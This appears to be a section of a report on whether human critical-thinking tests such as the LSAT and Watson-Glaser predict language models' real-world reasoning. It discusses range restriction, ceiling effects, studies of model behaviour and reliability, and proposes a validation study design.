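The LSAT has the best predictive record. Its scores correlate with first-year law school grades at .42 on average across 154 schools, with individual schools ranging from .15 to .61. They predict those grades better than undergraduate grades do, and the two together predict better than either alone. But law school grades mostly come from more exams. LSAT scores predict results less consistently on the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. AccessLex's *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies* reports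 that LSAT scores had some predictive relationship with bar results at only 5 of 19 schools.

Few critical-thinking tests have been compared with outcomes outside education, and Butler found no established criterion validity for the Ennis-Weir. The Halpern assessment is an exception. *Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment Predicts Real‐World Outcomes of Critical Thinking* (Butler, 2012) compared the test scores of 133 American adults and students with their answers to an inventory of unwelcome events, from ruining a load of laundry to being arrested for drunk driving. The inventory also records whether each event was possible, so someone who never drives gets no credit for avoiding a drunk-driving arrest. People with higher test scores reported a smaller share of the events.

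In 2017 Butler and two colleagues reported a similar correlation of −.33 between Halpern scores and reported events in a larger group, compared with −.26 for an intelligence test, and concluded that critical thinking was the better predictor. Brown and Ritchie (2019), in *Just another week in real-world science*, showed that a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .33) and that the published regression results did not match the published correlations. The weaker claim, that the Halpern score improves prediction beyond intelligence alone, is better supported. If the correlations are right, intelligence alone accounts for about 7% of the differences in reported events, and adding the Halpern score raises this to about 13%.

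### Why these figures do not carry over to models

A correlation lets a researcher predict an outcome from a score:

predicted outcome = average outcome + r × (SD of outcomes / SD of scores) × (score − average score)

Here r is the correlation and SD is the standard deviation. With r = .6, an applicant whose LSAT score is one standard deviation above average should get grades about 0.6 standard deviations above average. The correlation and the other numbers in the formula come from students, so putting in a language model's score gives a prediction for a student with that score.

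Some of the outcomes don't exist for models because they involve activities such as doing laundry or driving to a party. For others, such as the quality of a legal memo, researchers would have to estimate the averages, spreads and correlation again using data from models.

The new correlation could be much lower or higher, because a test predicts work partly through abilities it does not measure. For example, a person with a high LSAT score can usually remember what a client said last week. GPT-5 missed only one question on the April 2025 LSAT, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing long-term memories. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that a job may require a "hidden" capability of this kind that an AI system does not reliably have. This is more worrying while nobody knows whether the test items relate to each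 other in models as they do in people.

### How a ceiling hides a correlation

Even if LSAT scores did predict models' work, the best models now score so close to the maximum that a study might not detect it. LSAC's two figures of .42 and .60 show a milder version of the same problem. Law schools select students partly by LSAT score, so the scores of those who enrol vary less than the scores of those who apply. Psychologists call this restriction of range. If r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the spread of scores in the restricted group divided by the spread in the full group, the correlation in the restricted group is

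r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With a true correlation of .6 and the spread cut to a fifth (u = 0.2), this gives

r′ = 0.6 × 0.2 / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.04) = 0.12 / 0.809 ≈ .15

The formula assumes that the outcome rises in a straight line with the score, that outcomes vary around that line by the same amount at every score, and that only the test score determined who is in the restricted group. It fits LSAC's figures if enrolled students' scores vary about 62% as much as applicants' scores. LSAC uses a more elaborate correction.

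To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation, a researcher would need about 20 unrelated models if the true correlation were .6 and about 350 if it were .15. Far fewer than 350 unrelated models of that quality exist.

A ceiling can be a bigger problem than the formula suggests. The formula treats test-takers with similar scores as similar in ability, but two models that both score 98% may differ a great deal in how they would handle harder arguments. Near the ceiling, the remaining differences in score are mostly luck. On the new LSAT that Ku used, the scores of the five best models had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If each model had a 98% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The firm would therefore learn almost nothing from correlating those five scores with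 the quality of legal memos, and no formula could recover the differences in ability that the test didn't measure.

### A test that matched other tests but not behaviour

The most direct study of criterion validity in models concerns attitudes. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in related tasks. The sexism task was to write reference letters for men and women, the racism task was to recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving to a city, and the morality task was to advise people with dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

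Questionnaire scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of .47. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. Their correlations with the tasks were either weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled its letters for female candidates with phrases such as "her warm and generous spirit", which can count against candidates for senior jobs.

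These questionnaires don't test reasoning, and they are easier to answer misleadingly than reasoning tests are. Developers train models not to agree with openly sexist statements, but that training may have no effect on a reference letter, where the bias is less obvious. On the LSAT, a model has to find the flaw in a particular argument, so disowning bad arguments in general isn't enough to pass. The study is also small. It covered only 17 models, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of .47 runs from about zero to .77, and each questionnaire had only one matching task.

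Jung's results still give a reason for caution about reasoning tests. The questionnaires correlated with each other as theory predicts, which would count in their favour under Freiesleben's procedure, but they failed to predict behaviour. A critical-thinking test that correlates with other reasoning tests might fail in the same way, and only a comparison with real work would show whether it does.

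### Medical cases with and without users

Most people use a language model by talking to it, so a test that leaves out the conversation may overestimate how much the model helps them. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports the results of a randomized trial that Oxford researchers ran on this question with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

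| | Identified a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the models | Under 34.5 | Under 44.2 |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), users often didn't know what information the model needed. The models also gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and mixed good advice with bad, which users struggled to tell apart. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and saw both incomplete descriptions from users and misleading replies from models.

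The models' high score therefore depended on receiving a complete description of the case. Critical-thinking tests give test takers the same advantage. They know that a Watson-Glaser passage contains everything they need. But a client who describes a dispute to a lawyer may leave out the decisive fact, and the lawyer has to notice the gap and ask about it. Models often fail to point out missing information unless told to look for it, so their test scores may overestimate their usefulness to such a client.

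The trial is limited evidence about critical thinking. It tested medical knowledge as much as reasoning, and the three models are old, so current ones may ask better questions. Three models are also far too few to show whether a higher-scoring model helps its users more, which is what a buyer comparing scores wants to know. The trial does show that a model's accuracy when tested alone can be a very poor estimate of the accuracy of a person using it. The researchers found that simulated conversations also failed to predict these problems, so another model could not have adequately replaced the users.

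### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

A single score may also predict badly because it combines many abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced the single score with a profile in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics that rate a question from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and spotting which information is relevant. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, including the LSAT.

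The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would have suggested that the system would succeed, because its average ability is well above the task's average demand.

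They trained a program on a model's results for some questions to predict whether that model would answer others correctly. The program's only inputs were each question's ratings for the 18 demands and for how hard the answer was to guess. The table shows its results, averaged across the models. The middle column is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is the typical gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate.

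| What was new to the program | Ranking of right over wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The question | .84 | .01 |
| The whole type of task | .81 | .02 |
| The whole benchmark | .75 | .04 |

This is this section's best evidence that test results can predict how a model will perform on something new. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the program also did better than two others that used the text of the questions, one of them a fine-tuned Llama model. A plausible reason is that those programs had learned the wording of particular benchmarks, while the demand ratings mean the same thing on every benchmark.

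The predictions were worse on new benchmarks, where they would be most useful. The ranking score fell by .05 to .11 for reasoning models, compared with .01 to .06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is a shortage of very hard questions, which is the ceiling problem again. The method also needs thousands of rated answers from each model, so it can't make a single Watson-Glaser score predictive. It predicted only performance on other test questions, and the researchers acknowledge that their battery has few tasks in which a model has to interact with something or adapt to what happens.

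Their ratings also show that the LSAT requires several abilities at once, so an LSAT score doesn't measure logical reasoning alone. This mix may help the score predict law school grades, which also depend on several abilities, but it makes a low score harder to explain.

### Exam scores and paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to real use. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, even though several models from that year scored nearly perfectly on the LSAT. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

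The 2025 result shows that a model can score extremely well on the LSAT and still be unable to do most freelance work. People with such scores tend to be capable, but a buyer who expected the same of the model would have greatly overestimated the work it could do.

A freelance project can fail because of a missing file or an ugly drawing, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the models reasoned poorly or that their LSAT scores were false. Few law students with a score of 180 could complete a varied set of freelance projects to a professional standard either. Legal research or policy analysis would be a fairer test of what the LSAT is supposed to predict.

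GPT-5 already answered almost 99% of LSAT questions correctly, so its successors could gain only about one point on that test, while success on the freelance projects rose about sixteenfold, to 41.3%. The LSAT could hardly have detected whatever improved in the models over that year.

### Consistency and guessing

People who rely on a model at work also need to know how often it fails on things it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures this with 544 questions that most people would find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked models the same questions repeatedly.

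The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, those five solved an average of 85.8% of the question groups. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. The weakest of the 12 models in the published comparison scored 18.6%, although it could solve nearly every group at least some of the time.

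Some of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. People would also lose points under this rule. The researchers also kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts, so failures are more common on this test than on easy questions in general.

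The results are only indirectly relevant to critical thinking, because 73% of the wrong answers were on questions that required looking at a picture. They are more useful as a warning about how to report a score. A firm that runs the same kind of check on thousands of contracts needs to know how often the model gets *all* the variants right. Measuring that takes repeated runs, like Ku's on the LSAT, rather than a single sitting.

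Accuracy scores also don't show how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, guessed on 11% and 4%.

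Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first gives about 12 wrong answers and the second about one, and they leave the rest blank. Both would get the same score on a test like the LSAT, which gives no credit for leaving a question blank. Choosing "insufficient data" on the Watson-Glaser isn't the same as abstaining, because it is a claim about the evidence in the passage and can be wrong. AA-Omniscience measures knowledge, so a model that guesses at facts may still be careful about arguments. To find out, researchers would need a reasoning test that lets models abstain.

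### A study that would test prediction

To test whether critical-thinking scores predict how well models reason at work, researchers would first choose a specific outcome, such as the number of serious reasoning errors in a law firm's finished memos. Lawyers would write requests like those clients make, including some with missing facts or false premises, and use the models as they normally do. Other lawyers would grade the memos without knowing which model had helped. They would record reasoning errors separately from factual errors and missing documents, whereas the Remote Labor Index's success rate combines all three.

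The graders would have to agree reasonably well. Unreliable grades shrink a correlation, multiplying it by the square root of their reliability, so with a reliability of .5, a true correlation of .6 would appear as .6 × √.5 ≈ .42. Averaging several lawyers' grades for each memo would reduce this problem.

The test would need new questions, some hard enough that the best models miss many of them. Researchers would give it several times to a few dozen models from different developers, since closely related models add little information. They would also have to hold constant the software around each model, which can matter as much as the model itself. For coding, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates the contributions of the model and the software separately, and can then predict how a new combination of the two will do on tasks from a benchmark.

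A positive correlation would not be enough, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. The critical-thinking score should predict reasoning errors better than a cheap alternative, such as the model's average on ordinary benchmarks. Suppose both correlate at .6 with the quality of the memos and at .9 with each other. The correlation between the critical-thinking score and the memos, among models with the same benchmark average, is then

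(0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.6²)) ≈ .17

The benchmark average alone would explain 36% of the differences in quality, and adding the critical-thinking score would raise this only to about 38%, so the firm could skip the test. If the two scores correlated at only .5, adding the critical-thinking score would raise the figure to 48%, and the test would be worth giving.

Finally, the researchers would publish predictions for models they had not yet studied, including some from developers left out of the first analysis, before the lawyers graded those models' memos. They would predict the number of errors as well as the ranking, because a firm has to decide whether even the best model is good enough to use. If the predictions failed for the next generation of models, the firm would know not to rely on the score when choosing among them.
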